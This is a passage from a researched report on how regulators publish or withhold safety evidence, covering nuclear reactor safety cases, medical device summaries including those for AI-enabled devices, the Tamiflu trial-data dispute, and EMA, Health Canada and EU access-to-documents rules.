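Both countries let the company decide first what to delete, and a company has reasons to delete too much. Rivals and opponents of the project may read the document, and a manager is unlikely to get into trouble for withholding a harmless table. British guidance is meant to discourage this. The company must mark confidential information and give the regulators its reasons, and ONR warns that overprotecting documents complicates their handling and can cause delays. If someone requests a marked document under freedom of information law,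 the regulators must still consider whether the public interest favours releasing it.

Americans also have the protection of a sworn statement. Lying in one would be serious, but a broad claim of competitive harm is rarely a lie, and companies reuse much of the wording from one affidavit to the next. The regulator's staff also have little to gain from contesting a deletion, since they can do their work from the complete version. I expect them to catch a plainly improper deletion, but not to press hard over every number in a table.

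The American reader can at least see how large each gap is and look up the reason for it, but British guidance doesn't tell the company to print its reasons beside the deletions.

The length of the documents is a bigger obstacle for most people. ONR has specialists in every technical topic and still assesses by sampling. For the third step of the Rolls-Royce assessment, it agreed a schedule of more than 1,000 further documents. Residents near a proposed site won't read them, and neither will most journalists. The likely readers are rival companies, foreign regulators, consultants, academics and the few campaign groups with technical advisers. They can be valuable critics, but they inform the public only if they write about what they find. The regulators' own shorter texts are therefore still necessary, such as the public summary that the Environment Agency issued alongside its full assessment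 of the Rolls-Royce design.

### What the reforms of 2026 do to publication

Both countries are trying to license reactors faster. In a March 2026 policy paper, the UK government said it was giving ONR a statutory objective to further the government's growth, climate and national security goals. Two months later, the regulators announced a revised approach in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). They aim to complete a design assessment in two years and to issue guidance in spring 2027 that will replace the current rules for Generic Design Assessment. By September they had reported to ministers on the changes made or planned, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

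Several of the announced changes could affect the publication of safety cases, though none ends it. ONR wants a stable design and a full set of documents at the start of each assessment. If companies post those documents promptly, outsiders will have a more complete case to read from the beginning, but less time to comment on it. ONR and the environmental regulators also intend to issue one joint decision on whether a design is acceptable, instead of the separate decisions they issue now. That would be simpler to follow, but it could make differences between the regulators harder to see.

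The regulators will also rely more on the judgements of their counterparts abroad, so part of the reasoning behind a British decision may be in a foreign regulator's files. This is a small problem if the counterpart is the NRC, whose evaluations are public, and a larger one if the counterpart publishes less.

The most direct threat to publication is that companies can skip the generic assessment, which requires them to run a website and answer comments. ONR acknowledges that some are applying for site licences without one, and the new approach accommodates them. These companies don't have the same duties unless the new guidance extends them. The regulators are also reviewing public engagement to make it more flexible and efficient, and they haven't yet said how this will affect the comments process.

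The Rolls-Royce design is still going through the existing assessment process. In 2024 ONR expected to finish assessing it in December 2026, but the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026) gives February 2027 as the start of the public consultation.

Part 53, a new set of US licensing rules for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes it as an option alongside the existing licensing routes, which remain in place. The rule on withholding is in a different part of the regulations and covers licensing records in general, so applicants under Part 53 should still have to justify their deletions in the same way. In May 2025, the president also ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. Faster reviews may allow fewer rounds of written questions, which often let outsiders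 see what the staff doubted.

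## Short public summaries for medical devices

Device regulators have mostly relied on short public summaries rather than documents as long as a reactor company's safety case. The manufacturer drafts the summary under fixed headings, and a second party checks it against the confidential dossier before it goes online. The argument for this approach is that a surgeon comparing two heart valves has limited time and a patient has limited technical knowledge, so an accurate account they can finish may help them more than a redacted dossier. A summary written for publication also needs few redactions, because the manufacturer can leave out trade secrets from the start.

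The drawback is that the author can also leave out other information without readers noticing, because these summaries don't mark gaps with brackets as reactor documents do. The fixed headings and the second reader are supposed to limit this.

### The American summary of a high-risk device

In the United States, the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves and implanted defibrillators, generally need premarket approval from the FDA. The application is so large that the FDA's *PMA Application Contents* asks for a table of contents giving the volume and page of every item. The FDA must publish a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data, usually tens of pages long, as soon as it issues the order approving a device. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template* attributes this requirement to the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act.

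The FDA treats the document as its own. The template is written for agency staff as the authors, and FDA training slides describe it as where the agency "summarizes basis for PMA Approval". But the company writes the first draft, as Zielinski Duggan (2021) of the law firm Hogan Lovells told an industry audience. In 2008 the FDA advised applicants that a properly written summary section in their application could be the basis for the agency's text. It told them to avoid biased presentation and promotional claims, and suggested that writing the section should help them find incomplete reporting and study design flaws before a reviewer did.

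The finished summary covers:

- what the device is for, how it works and who should not have it
- alternative treatments and the device's marketing history
- possible adverse effects
- laboratory, animal and clinical studies
- the advice of any outside panel and the FDA's conclusions.

The section on the main clinical study normally gives its design, the number of patients enrolled and followed, the results on the chosen outcomes, and the complications. The federal rule in the eCFR requires the summary to include any adverse effects on health, so a company can't get approval and tell readers only about the benefits.

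The FDA generally does not release a device's application file before approval, even if the company has announced its application. According to Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. PART 814*, an unofficial copy of the device rules, the agency may release a summary of some of the safety and effectiveness data before then. It can do so when the data are relevant to a pending issue that the public is considering, such as a question before an advisory panel.

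### The thinner summary for devices cleared as equivalent

Most devices that the FDA reviews take a different route, known as 510(k) after a section of the statute. The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year this way, compared with a few dozen original premarket approvals.

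The company writes the public summary for these devices, called the 510(k) summary. It names the predicate, states the intended use and compares the new device's technology with the predicate's. It also briefly describes any laboratory or clinical tests the company relied on. Many devices need no clinical study for clearance, so the summary may contain no results from patients. The FDA checks that the required elements are present and posts the summary within 30 days of clearance, but it doesn't normally add its own reasoning, which it does for high-risk devices. A company can choose not to write a summary if it promises to send the information, without trade secrets, to anyone who asks.

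A summary of this kind also depends on evidence about other products. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the chain of predicates behind DePuy's ASR XL hip implant through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. Someone who read only the summary would have learned which older products the implant resembled, but little about how its new combination of parts would perform in a patient.

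In *Lack of Publicly Available Scientific Evidence on the Safety and Effectiveness of Implanted Medical Devices*, Zuckerman, Brown and Das (2014) looked for public scientific data on 50 implants that the FDA had cleared. They found it for only 8 of the 50, and for 31 of the 1,105 predicates that the companies had listed, though the law requires the scientific evidence of substantial equivalence to be publicly available. The FDA may have seen more than the public did, but people choosing an implant had very little evidence to help them decide.

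### The European summary and its validation

Europe began requiring device summaries later. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* notes that clinical data on devices, unlike data on medicines, previously didn't have to be public when a product entered the EU market. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, still keeps the submitted data confidential. But its Article 32 requires a Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance for all implantable devices and all class III devices, the highest risk class, except custom-made and investigational ones.

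The duty to publish a summary is broad. *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* explains that even dental fillings count as implants. The law exempts fillings from the implant card given to patients, but it has no similar exemption from the summary.

Article 32 requires the manufacturer's summary to identify the device, its purpose and the patients it is meant for, and to explain how it differs from earlier versions. The summary must also describe alternative treatments, summarise the clinical evaluation and any follow-up after sale, suggest suitable training for users, and state the remaining risks and side effects. The section on alternatives is particularly useful to patients because manufacturers have little commercial reason to mention other treatments.

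The template comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2022), a revision of the guidance known as MDCG 2019-9. The group, which represents the member states, asks for a balanced account that includes unfavourable and inconclusive data, but its guidance is not legally binding. The first part of the summary is for health professionals. For most implants, and for class III devices that patients use themselves, there is also a separate part for patients in plain language, and the group recommends testing it on lay readers. The 2022 revision changed little of substance, though MedTech Dive reports that it added a requirement for a unique reference number.

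A notified body then validates the summary. It must confirm that all the required elements are present, "accurately presented" and consistent with the latest technical file, according to guidance quoted by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff. This check is useful because the notified body holds confidential documents. But it compares the manufacturer's summary with the manufacturer's other documents, so if a clinical report in the file understates a complication, a summary that repeats the report can pass.

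European summaries also contain less of the reviewer's opinion than American ones. An FDA summary includes the agency's conclusions about the evidence, while a European summary gives the manufacturer's account, which a notified body has approved. The notified body's own assessment, including any doubts it had to resolve, stays confidential.

The notified body needs to validate the summary in only one language, although a manufacturer that doesn't work in English must also provide an English version. According to Lionbridge, a translation company, the notified body uploads the validated version to EUDAMED, the EU's device database, along with the certificate, and adds translations within 15 days of receiving them. The countries where the device is sold determine which languages the manufacturer must provide, so patients are more likely to find a clinical summary in their own language than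 a European public assessment report.

EUDAMED took years longer than planned. In the meantime, manufacturers posted summaries on their own websites or supplied them on request, so readers had no single place to look. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* describes a phased roll-out. The part of the database that holds certificates and summaries became compulsory in May 2026, but notified bodies have longer to enter older certificates. A count of the summaries in EUDAMED in 2026 would therefore understate how many exist.

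### What the headings secure

Fixed headings make products easier to compare. *Summary of safety and clinical performance*, from BSI, a large notified body, says publication is likely to allow direct comparison of the clinical evidence for competing devices, and warns manufacturers that this may cause marketing and legal difficulties. Fixed headings would also make it obvious if a section on side effects were missing. But within each section, the manufacturer still chooses which results to stress and how much detail to give.

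*Strength of Study Evidence Examined by the FDA in Premarket Approval of Cardiovascular Devices* (Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, 2009) used the US regulator's public summaries for 78 approvals to examine 123 studies. Only 27% of the studies were randomised, and 65% of the approvals rested on a single study. Without the summaries, outsiders would have struggled to find out how weak some of the evidence was. But the summaries' headings did not prevent them from omitting basic facts. When the same researchers looked for the sex of the participants, the summaries gave no figure for 28% of the studies.

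Summaries can still tell readers more than the medical journals do. Chang, Dhruva and colleagues (2015), in *Selective reporting in trials of high risk cardiovascular devices*, identified 177 studies in FDA summaries for 106 devices and searched for matching journal articles. They found them for only 86 studies, or 49%. Where an article existed, they compared its main results with the FDA's version:

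| Main result in the journal article | Share of 152 results |
|---|---|
| Identical to the FDA summary | 45% |
| Similar | 23% |
| Substantially different | 11% |
| Impossible to compare | 20% |

This is the best evidence for short public summaries. The FDA's summaries reported half of these studies when no journal had, and they let readers notice when an article gave a different result. The comparison doesn't establish that the FDA's summaries were right in each case, because the researchers compared two public accounts and didn't have the patient data.

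That limit applies to any summary. Suppose a company reports that 10 of 200 patients needed a repeat operation within two years, so 95% of the implants survived. If it left out 8 more operations because it attributed them to surgical error, including them would lower the figure to 91%. A good summary would state the rule for counting failures, but a reader would need the case records to judge whether the company applied it fairly.

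Researchers have studied whether these documents are complete much more than whether patients can understand them. A separate patient section is sensible, but having one doesn't mean that patients find it, finish it or make better decisions because of it.

### What summaries disclose about AI-enabled devices

The template works less well for software that reads scans or flags abnormal heart rhythms. The software's accuracy can fall when a hospital uses a different scanner or treats different patients from those in the test data, so readers need to know where the data came from and which patients they covered. Most AI-enabled devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k), which has the less detailed summary.

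*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines the public FDA summaries for 130 AI devices. Of these summaries, 59 gave no sample size for the evaluation and 93 did not mention testing at more than one site. Only 17 mentioned that the company had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

Later reviews covered many more devices and found similar gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices. Only 3.6% of their public summaries gave the race or ethnicity of study participants, 81.6% omitted participants' age, and fewer than half gave detailed performance results. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on whether their summaries disclosed 17 items about the data, the model and its performance, and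 the average score was 3.3 out of 17.

These scores measure disclosure, not how well the devices work or what the FDA saw. A company might have submitted excellent subgroup results and left them out of the summary, where they weren't required. That fault in the template is easy to fix. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 included a sample 510(k) summary with a model card, which is a short standard description of an AI model, its data and its performance.

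In Europe, much of this software has no official public summary because it is neither implantable nor in class III. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) therefore had to rely on what vendors chose to publish about 14 radiology products. It scored this material against questions about development, testing, ethics and deployment. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%. The sample is small, but the spread suggests that disclosure varies widely when each company decides for itself what to publish.

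### What the Commission's proposal would remove

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 16 December 2025, would narrow the European duty in four ways.

| | Present law | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | All implantable and class III devices, except custom-made and investigational ones | Class III and implantable class IIb devices, with a further exemption for well-established technologies |
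| Readers | The intended user and, where relevant, the patient | The intended user |
| Check | A notified body validates the summary | The notified body receives the draft but need not validate it separately |
| Upload to EUDAMED | The notified body | The manufacturer must ensure it is there |

The Commission argues that summaries are costly to write and update. It would require them only where a notified body systematically assesses the technical file. It considers separate validation unnecessary because the draft summary is already in that file. *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, calls the end of validation a key practical benefit for manufacturers.

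The case for covering fewer devices is fairly strong. Few people will miss a clinical summary of a familiar dental filling or surgical staple, and small manufacturers would save money. The case for removing validation is weaker, because validation is a large part of what distinguishes the summary from a brochure. Under the proposed text, a notified body would have the draft, but nobody would have to confirm that the version the manufacturer later posts is complete and matches the evidence.

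Losing the patient version would matter most for implants. The intended user of an artificial hip is the surgeon, so a manufacturer could meet the new duty with a document that the patient can't understand. The Commission justifies the change on grounds of cost and doesn't discuss whether patients use the current versions.

The proposal is not yet law. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* reports that the member of the European Parliament leading work on it suggested more than 130 amendments in July 2026. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to a Romanian news report, Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The report doesn't mention the summaries. According to it, the full Parliament is expected to vote during the 14–17 December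 session, after which negotiations with the member states' governments can begin. The present Article 32 stays in force until the two sides agree on a new text and it takes effect.

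## The view that outsiders need the underlying evidence

Nobody can check a committee's long report on a medicine, or a manufacturer's short summary of an implant, without seeing the evidence it summarises. Some critics therefore want outsiders to have that evidence so they can redo the analysis. The best known of these critics are reviewers at Cochrane, an international network that pools trial results to judge treatments. The medical journal BMJ and the French drug bulletin Prescrire have campaigned alongside them.

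They most want the clinical study report, the full report of one drug trial that a company writes for regulators. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) explains that it has the same parts as a journal article but far more detail, including the trial's protocol, the statistical analysis plan and long tables of results. It can run to thousands of pages. With the protocol, a reader can check whether the company reported the outcomes it had set out to measure.

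According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, checked study reports and journal articles for 12 basic items about each trial, such as how the investigators randomised patients and what side effects they recorded. The 101 study reports IQWiG held gave complete information on 90% of the items, compared with 46% for journal articles. A complete report can still be wrong, since the company wrote it, but it gives readers more to test.

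Doshi and colleagues also make an ethical argument for disclosure. The public takes and pays for medicines, and people volunteer for trials on the understanding that the results will add to medical knowledge. The reviewers accept that there can be reasons to withhold information, but think each has a remedy. They say redaction can protect patients' privacy, and analysts should register their plans in advance because rivals or opponents might search a large file for misleading results. They found no trade secrets in the lightly redacted study reports that EMA had sent them, though a competitor might have spotted something they missed.

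Prescrire's 2022 editorial *The EMA is withholding too much information* argues that there is "no valid reason" to hide trial methods or results. It objects above all to companies treating evidence of a drug's limitations as commercially sensitive.

Five European regulators replied to the Cochrane reviewers in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012). They agreed that access had to widen, but worried about patients' privacy and about poor reanalyses by people with vested interests.

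### How a pooled analysis led to a stockpile

The argument became famous because of oseltamivir, an influenza drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. The FDA approved it in 1999 and the EU in 2002. In 2003 Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials from before the American approval and reported large benefits. Of the patients on oseltamivir, 4.6% developed a chest infection that led to antibiotics, compared with 10.3% on placebo, and 0.7% were admitted to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. Roche had sponsored all ten trials, funded the pooled analysis and employed some of its authors, as Jefferson and Doshi (2014) recount in *Multisystem failure*.

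Governments began buying the drug in bulk in 2004 and 2005, fearing an avian influenza pandemic. British and American plans both assumed that treatment would cut hospital admissions by about half. By 2009 the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth. Planners cared much more about admissions than about how quickly patients felt better, because a pandemic can fill hospitals.

Cochrane's January 2006 review also concluded that oseltamivir reduces complications such as pneumonia, relying mainly on Kaiser's paper. In 2009, with a new influenza virus spreading, the British and Australian governments asked for a quick update of the review. A reader then alerted the reviewers that only two of the ten trials pooled in Kaiser's paper had been published. Everyone outside Roche and the regulators had been relying on the pooled summary for the other eight.

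### Four years of requests

The reviewers asked Kaiser's team for the data. The team didn't have it and referred them to Roche, which offered access if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would have required them to keep all the data secret and not reveal that the agreement existed, so they refused. In December 2009 they reported that they were no longer sure whether oseltamivir reduced complications.

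That month Roche promised in the BMJ to make full study reports available "within the coming days" to scientists doing legitimate analyses. It then released 3,195 pages, which contained no complete report. Meanwhile, the BMJ and Channel 4 News found that a ghostwriter had worked on one of the published trials. They also found that Roche's largest treatment trial had been published only as a conference abstract, under the name of a professor who didn't remember taking part.

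Doshi and colleagues quote, with dates, Roche's reasons for not sending the rest. The company said that another group was already analysing the data, that some of the reviewers lacked independence, and that the reviewers had all the detail they needed. In April 2011 it added that reviewing detailed information on benefits and risks was the role of regulators. This was its most serious argument, because it is also the argument for relying on a regulator's public assessment, but it assumes that the regulator has read everything.

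In 2011 EMA answered a freedom of information request from the reviewers with more than 20,000 pages from 16 study reports, only one of which was complete. Roche had not given EMA the full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because EMA had not expressly asked for them. Releasing everything in EMA's files would therefore not have given the reviewers the full reports for those trials.

The BMJ began publishing the reviewers' correspondence with Roche and the health agencies in October 2012. The next year GlaxoSmithKline, which makes the similar inhaled drug zanamivir, dropped its demand for a contract and sent full reports on 30 trials. Roche then released 77 reports without restrictions on their use.

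### What the study reports showed

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is a Cochrane review based on 107 study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. The study reports ran to more than 160,000 pages. The reviewers judged 53 trials to be soundly designed and analysed 46 of them, including 20 trials of oseltamivir with 9,623 participants. Manufacturers sponsored all the trials, which compared a drug with placebo.

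In adults taking oseltamivir, symptoms first eased 16.8 hours sooner, after 6.3 days instead of 7. The drug caused nausea in about one in 28 patients and vomiting in one in 22.

The reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Jefferson and Doshi put the relative risk for adults at 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.50), so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 43% reduction to a 50% increase. This range narrowly excludes the halving that pandemic planners had assumed, but it doesn't exclude a smaller benefit.

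The result for pneumonia was more favourable, with oseltamivir appearing to prevent one case for every 100 adults treated. But there were only 66 cases, no trial had defined pneumonia, and no study report on treatment gave results for pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant. Roche said at a meeting in 2013 that it hadn't asked doctors to look actively for complications. Outsiders could see from the study reports that this evidence was weak, but they couldn't use the reports to strengthen it.

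Some trials tested the drug as prevention. *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), the reviewers' companion paper in the BMJ, reports 55% fewer cases of symptomatic influenza among people who took it. The reviewers found no evidence that it stopped people from passing on the virus. They also found more headaches and about one extra psychiatric event for every 94 people, although the confidence interval was very wide, from 36 to 1,538.

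### The reanalysis that found more benefit

Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, reached a more favourable result from much of the same evidence. They analysed individual data on 4,328 patients in nine Roche trials, concentrating on those with confirmed influenza. In this group, symptoms ended about 25 hours sooner with oseltamivir. Chest infections needing antibiotics fell from 8.7% to 4.9%, and hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%. They also found more nausea and vomiting, but no psychiatric effect. The Cochrane team had found psychiatric events in prevention trials, which this analysis did not include.

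Roche funded the work through an unrestricted grant to a foundation, according to acknowledgments reproduced by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM, 2015). Dobson and colleagues state that neither Roche nor the foundation had a role in the analysis. The funding is a reason to examine the method closely, but the more important disagreement is about whom the analysis should count.

The Cochrane team counted everyone whom the trials had randomised, because doctors often prescribe without knowing whether a patient has influenza. Dobson and colleagues asked another reasonable question, which was what an influenza drug does to influenza, but answering it requires identifying the infected patients, and that is difficult. The trials relied partly on a rise in antibodies, and Jefferson and colleagues had found that fewer patients on oseltamivir than on placebo showed a fourfold rise.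 If the drug dampens the antibody response, some infected patients on oseltamivir would count as uninfected, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Members of the Cochrane team were among those who criticised the reanalysis in letters to the *Lancet*, and Dobson and colleagues replied.

Later trials have strengthened the doubts about hospital admissions. Hanula and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, pooled 15 trials, including several large ones started by independent researchers. Like Dobson and colleagues, they looked at people with confirmed infection, 6,166 in all. The relative risk of admission was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.29, so even limiting the analysis to these patients, which had favoured the drug, no longer showed a clear benefit. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Antiviral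 Medications for Treatment of Nonsevere Influenza*, examined 73 trials of various antivirals and concluded with high certainty that oseltamivir has little or no effect on admissions, even for high-risk patients.

Some specialists have not changed their minds about antivirals. A specialist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center still credits them with preventing secondary bacterial infections and the antibiotic use that follows, according to CIDRAP's *Experts say recent network meta-analysis won't change flu antiviral practices*.

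| Claim about oseltamivir | What the evidence now supports |
|---|---|
| Trials show that treatment halves hospital admissions | This claim fell. Dobson and colleagues found a large reduction, but the larger analyses don't confirm it |
| Treatment prevents pneumonia and other chest infections | Still disputed, because the original trials lacked firm diagnoses |
| Widespread use slows the spread of the virus | Trials have not shown it |
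| Treatment shortens symptoms | This survived: about 17 hours for everyone treated and 25 for those with confirmed influenza |
| Taking the drug in advance prevents influenza with symptoms | This survived |

None of this settled whether oseltamivir helps people in intensive care. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that observational studies had consistently suggested fewer deaths among the severely ill, but there were no trials to pool. In June 2026 the investigators of REMAP-CAP, a large international trial, presented a result in the opposite direction. *Leading you up the Garden Path*, from Trust the Evidence, a newsletter by authors of the Cochrane reviews, reports that 13.7% of critically ill patients who received no antiviral died within 90 days (17 of 124), compared with 19.8% of those who took oseltamivir for five days and 19.4% of those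 who took it for ten.

These results are preliminary, and one explanation is that patients received the drug too late for it to help. The monitoring committee of another trial, RECOVERY, examined the results and let that trial's comparison continue in critically ill patients. The final answer will come from new experiments, because Roche's files from the 1990s didn't contain it.

### What the FDA had already told the public

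The FDA had published the main doubt about Tamiflu years before the campaign, writing on the label that the drug "has not been shown to prevent such complications", meaning serious bacterial infections. In 2000 it told Roche that advertising a 45% reduction in secondary infections was "false or misleading". Jefferson and Doshi count six uses of "modest" in a four-page review by an FDA medical officer. They also say that the FDA was the only body to rerun the analyses and review some study reports thoroughly.

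This is good evidence that regulators should publish their own assessments. A pandemic planner who had read the label, but none of the study reports, would have had reason to question the stockpile.

But *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* points out that product information from Europe's regulator, the EMA, stated that Tamiflu significantly reduced complications. Someone who compared the American and European texts could see that they conflicted, but not which one to believe. Neither text made plain that the FDA had the full study reports and the EMA only parts of them, which would have helped readers decide. According to Doshi and colleagues, the FDA also never challenged other American health agencies when they made the stronger claim. The doubt was public, but the planners either missed it or gave it little weight.

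### Access on request in Europe

EMA announced in November 2010 that it intended to make study reports routinely available once it had decided on a drug. Its document access policy, Policy 0043, lets people request reports and other documents it holds, with anything it considers confidential or personal removed.

The policy covers older medicines, which matters because many drugs in use, including Tamiflu, were approved before EMA published any trial reports. But requesters need to know what to ask for, and Doshi and colleagues complained that regulators don't publish inventories of their documents. Prescrire reported in 2022 that answers took several months and arrived with important clinical data redacted. Companies have also sued to stop some releases.

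### Publication without a request

Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, EMA publishes the clinical reports from an application after the procedure ends, without waiting for a request. The package includes the company's overview and summaries of the clinical evidence, along with the study reports. Appendices contain the protocol, a sample of the form investigators used to record data, and the statistical methods.

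Policy 0070 has operated only intermittently. *Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024), a presentation by an EMA specialist, attributes its suspension in 2018 to the agency's plan for coping with Brexit, which forced the EMA to move from London to Amsterdam. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* adds the pandemic as a reason the suspension lasted so long.

| Date | Scope of publication under Policy 0070 |
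|---|---|
| October 2016 | EMA publishes its first clinical reports |
| December 2018 | EMA suspends the policy |
| 2020 | Publication resumes for COVID-19 medicines only |
| September 2023 | EMA extends it to medicines with new active substances |
| Spring 2025 | EMA adds other new applications, new forms or strengths of existing medicines, and major new uses |

The present scope, which dates from spring 2025, includes applications that EMA's committee rejects and ones that companies withdraw. Quigley (2024) set out the plan in *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit*, another EMA presentation. Kirkegaard (2025), a consultant writing in the trade press, says it has applied since April 2025, while Instem, a software supplier, dates the launch to May in *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*.

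The policy excludes generics, biosimilars and hybrid medicines (near-copies whose makers must add some data of their own). The law blog LexBlog explains that such applications usually contain little clinical data. Excluding them is a sensible way to save effort. The suspension left a more serious gap, because EMA assessed many new medicines during those years without publishing their reports. Its plans for 2025 also covered "legacy" data from earlier procedures.

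Readers need an account with EMA and must accept its terms of use. They can view the reports on screen or download and print them. Companies can propose redactions, and the amount removed has varied between packages.

Policy 0070 would not have resolved the Tamiflu dispute even if it had existed in 2009. EMA had assessed the drug years earlier, and it can't publish study reports that a company never sent. The policy works best for a new medicine whose maker has submitted complete reports.

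### Health Canada's public release

Canada has gone further in some respects. In 2018 Doshi won a court case against Health Canada, the national regulator, which had refused to give him unpublished trial data on Tamiflu and other products unless he signed a confidentiality agreement. Under regulations introduced in 2019, most clinical information in an application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its final decision.

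Health Canada posts the material online through its Public Release of Clinical Information programme, which covers drugs and the higher-risk classes of medical devices, whereas EMA's covers only medicines. People can also ask Health Canada to publish information from past applications. This is better than sending documents to one requester at a time, because everyone can read what is posted.

The regulations leave two kinds of clinical information confidential: data that the company did not use to support its proposed conditions of use, and descriptions of tests or methods that only that manufacturer uses. If a company tested a drug for a second disease, failed, and dropped that claim from its application, the exception for unused data could hide side effects from the trial that might matter to anyone taking the drug.

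EMA intended its expansion in 2025 to align with the Canadian programme, according to Certara, a company that sells drug-development software and services.

### The missing patient-level data

Neither EMA nor Health Canada routinely publishes data on individual patients. The study reports they release consist mainly of text and tables of grouped patient data, without the appendices that list patients individually. RAPS's *EMA updates guidance on clinical data publication* reports that EMA's guidance also lets companies remove individual patients' data from the list of abnormal laboratory results.

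The tables in study reports are enough for many purposes. The Cochrane team used study reports to find unpublished trials, compare results with protocols and recalculate the average effects. But one table may show how many patients on each treatment had pneumonia and another how many had confirmed influenza, without either showing how many had both. An analyst needs a row of data for each patient to work that out, or to see how the results change under a different definition of pneumonia.

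Dobson and colleagues could do this because Roche gave them the data and answered their questions about it. Critics who had only the study reports could dispute the choice of patients but couldn't rerun the analysis with a different selection. On this point the Tamiflu campaign won less than it seemed to, because Roche still held the most detailed evidence.

The main reason for withholding individual patient data is privacy. Removing names may not protect someone with a rare disease if the data still include an age, a country and the date of an operation. EMA originally expected a later phase of Policy 0070 to cover individual patient data, but the 2025 expansion didn't. Researchers who want the data usually have to apply to the company or through a platform such as Yale University's Open Data Access Project. They must explain their plans and accept conditions on how they use the data.

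## The companies' case for confidentiality, and how EU courts tested it

Stockebrandt's *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* (2020), a paper for a German think tank, reports that pharmaceutical companies made up about 47% of those who asked EMA for documents in 2018. Many companies accept disclosure for non-commercial purposes, according to Arnold & Porter's *Transparency Of Pre-Clinical And Clinical Trial Data In The EU* (2019). But they object when rivals can get the same documents, and EU law doesn't require requesters to say why they want them.

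### What a company stands to lose

A company spends years and large sums on the trials in its dossier. If a competitor can use the results without paying for them, it can sell a copy for less, and the next company has less reason to run the trials.

EU law deals with part of this problem through data exclusivity. *Pharmaceutical Data Exclusivity in the Light of Access to Clinical Data* (Roussakis, 2023) explains that for eight years after a new medicine is authorised, nobody may use the original company's data to support an application for a generic version. No generic may go on sale until ten years after authorisation, or eleven in some cases. These rules limit what a rival can do with the data, whether or not the rival has read them.

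EU data exclusivity doesn't apply outside the EU. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, obliges members to protect undisclosed test data on new chemical substances against unfair commercial use, but it doesn't set a period of protection or require exclusivity. In a country that has no data exclusivity but makes every applicant submit trial results, a rival could file a study report obtained from EMA to support its own version of the drug.

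PTC Therapeutics, which sells the Duchenne muscular dystrophy treatment Translarna, said one reason it sued EMA was that competitors could use its data to get copies approved in other countries before its patents expired (Outsourcing-Pharma, *EMA data transparency regulation upheld in ‘landmark rulings’*, 2018). Disclosure adds less risk where the regulator will approve a copy because the original is already approved elsewhere, since the copier then needs no study report. A patent, where the company has one, may also keep an approved copy off the market.

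A report can be valuable even if most of the facts in it are public. EMA's committee decided against PTC's Duchenne drug, Translarna, in January 2014, then recommended it in May after PTC asked for a re-examination. A company developing another Duchenne drug would want to know which patients PTC had chosen, what it had measured and how it had presented the results. PTC called the report a "road map" for rivals and said it was worth more as a whole than its separate parts.

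Data exclusivity doesn't protect against this, because a rival that learns from the report and then runs its own trials hasn't copied anything. But such learning is also one of the benefits of disclosure. If the rival avoids a badly chosen outcome measure, fewer patients take part in a trial that can't answer its question.

PTC also warned that companies would lose confidence in the procedure if EMA released their submissions. Companies might then volunteer less information. They can't lawfully omit trials they are required to report, so this concern applies mainly to optional material, such as exploratory analyses or frank discussion of a study's weaknesses. The argument is plausible for that material but very hard to test, because nobody can count the analyses that companies chose not to submit.

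### The test in Regulation 1049/2001

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold. EU medicines law applies the regulation to EMA, and the right covers documents EMA has received as well as those it wrote. Requests for study reports are subject to the following test.

1. EMA consults the company that submitted the report. It has 15 working days to answer the requester, or 30 in exceptional cases.
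2. It considers whether an exception applies. Article 4(2) protects commercial interests, including intellectual property. Article 4(3) protects decisions that EMA hasn't yet taken, if release would seriously undermine them.
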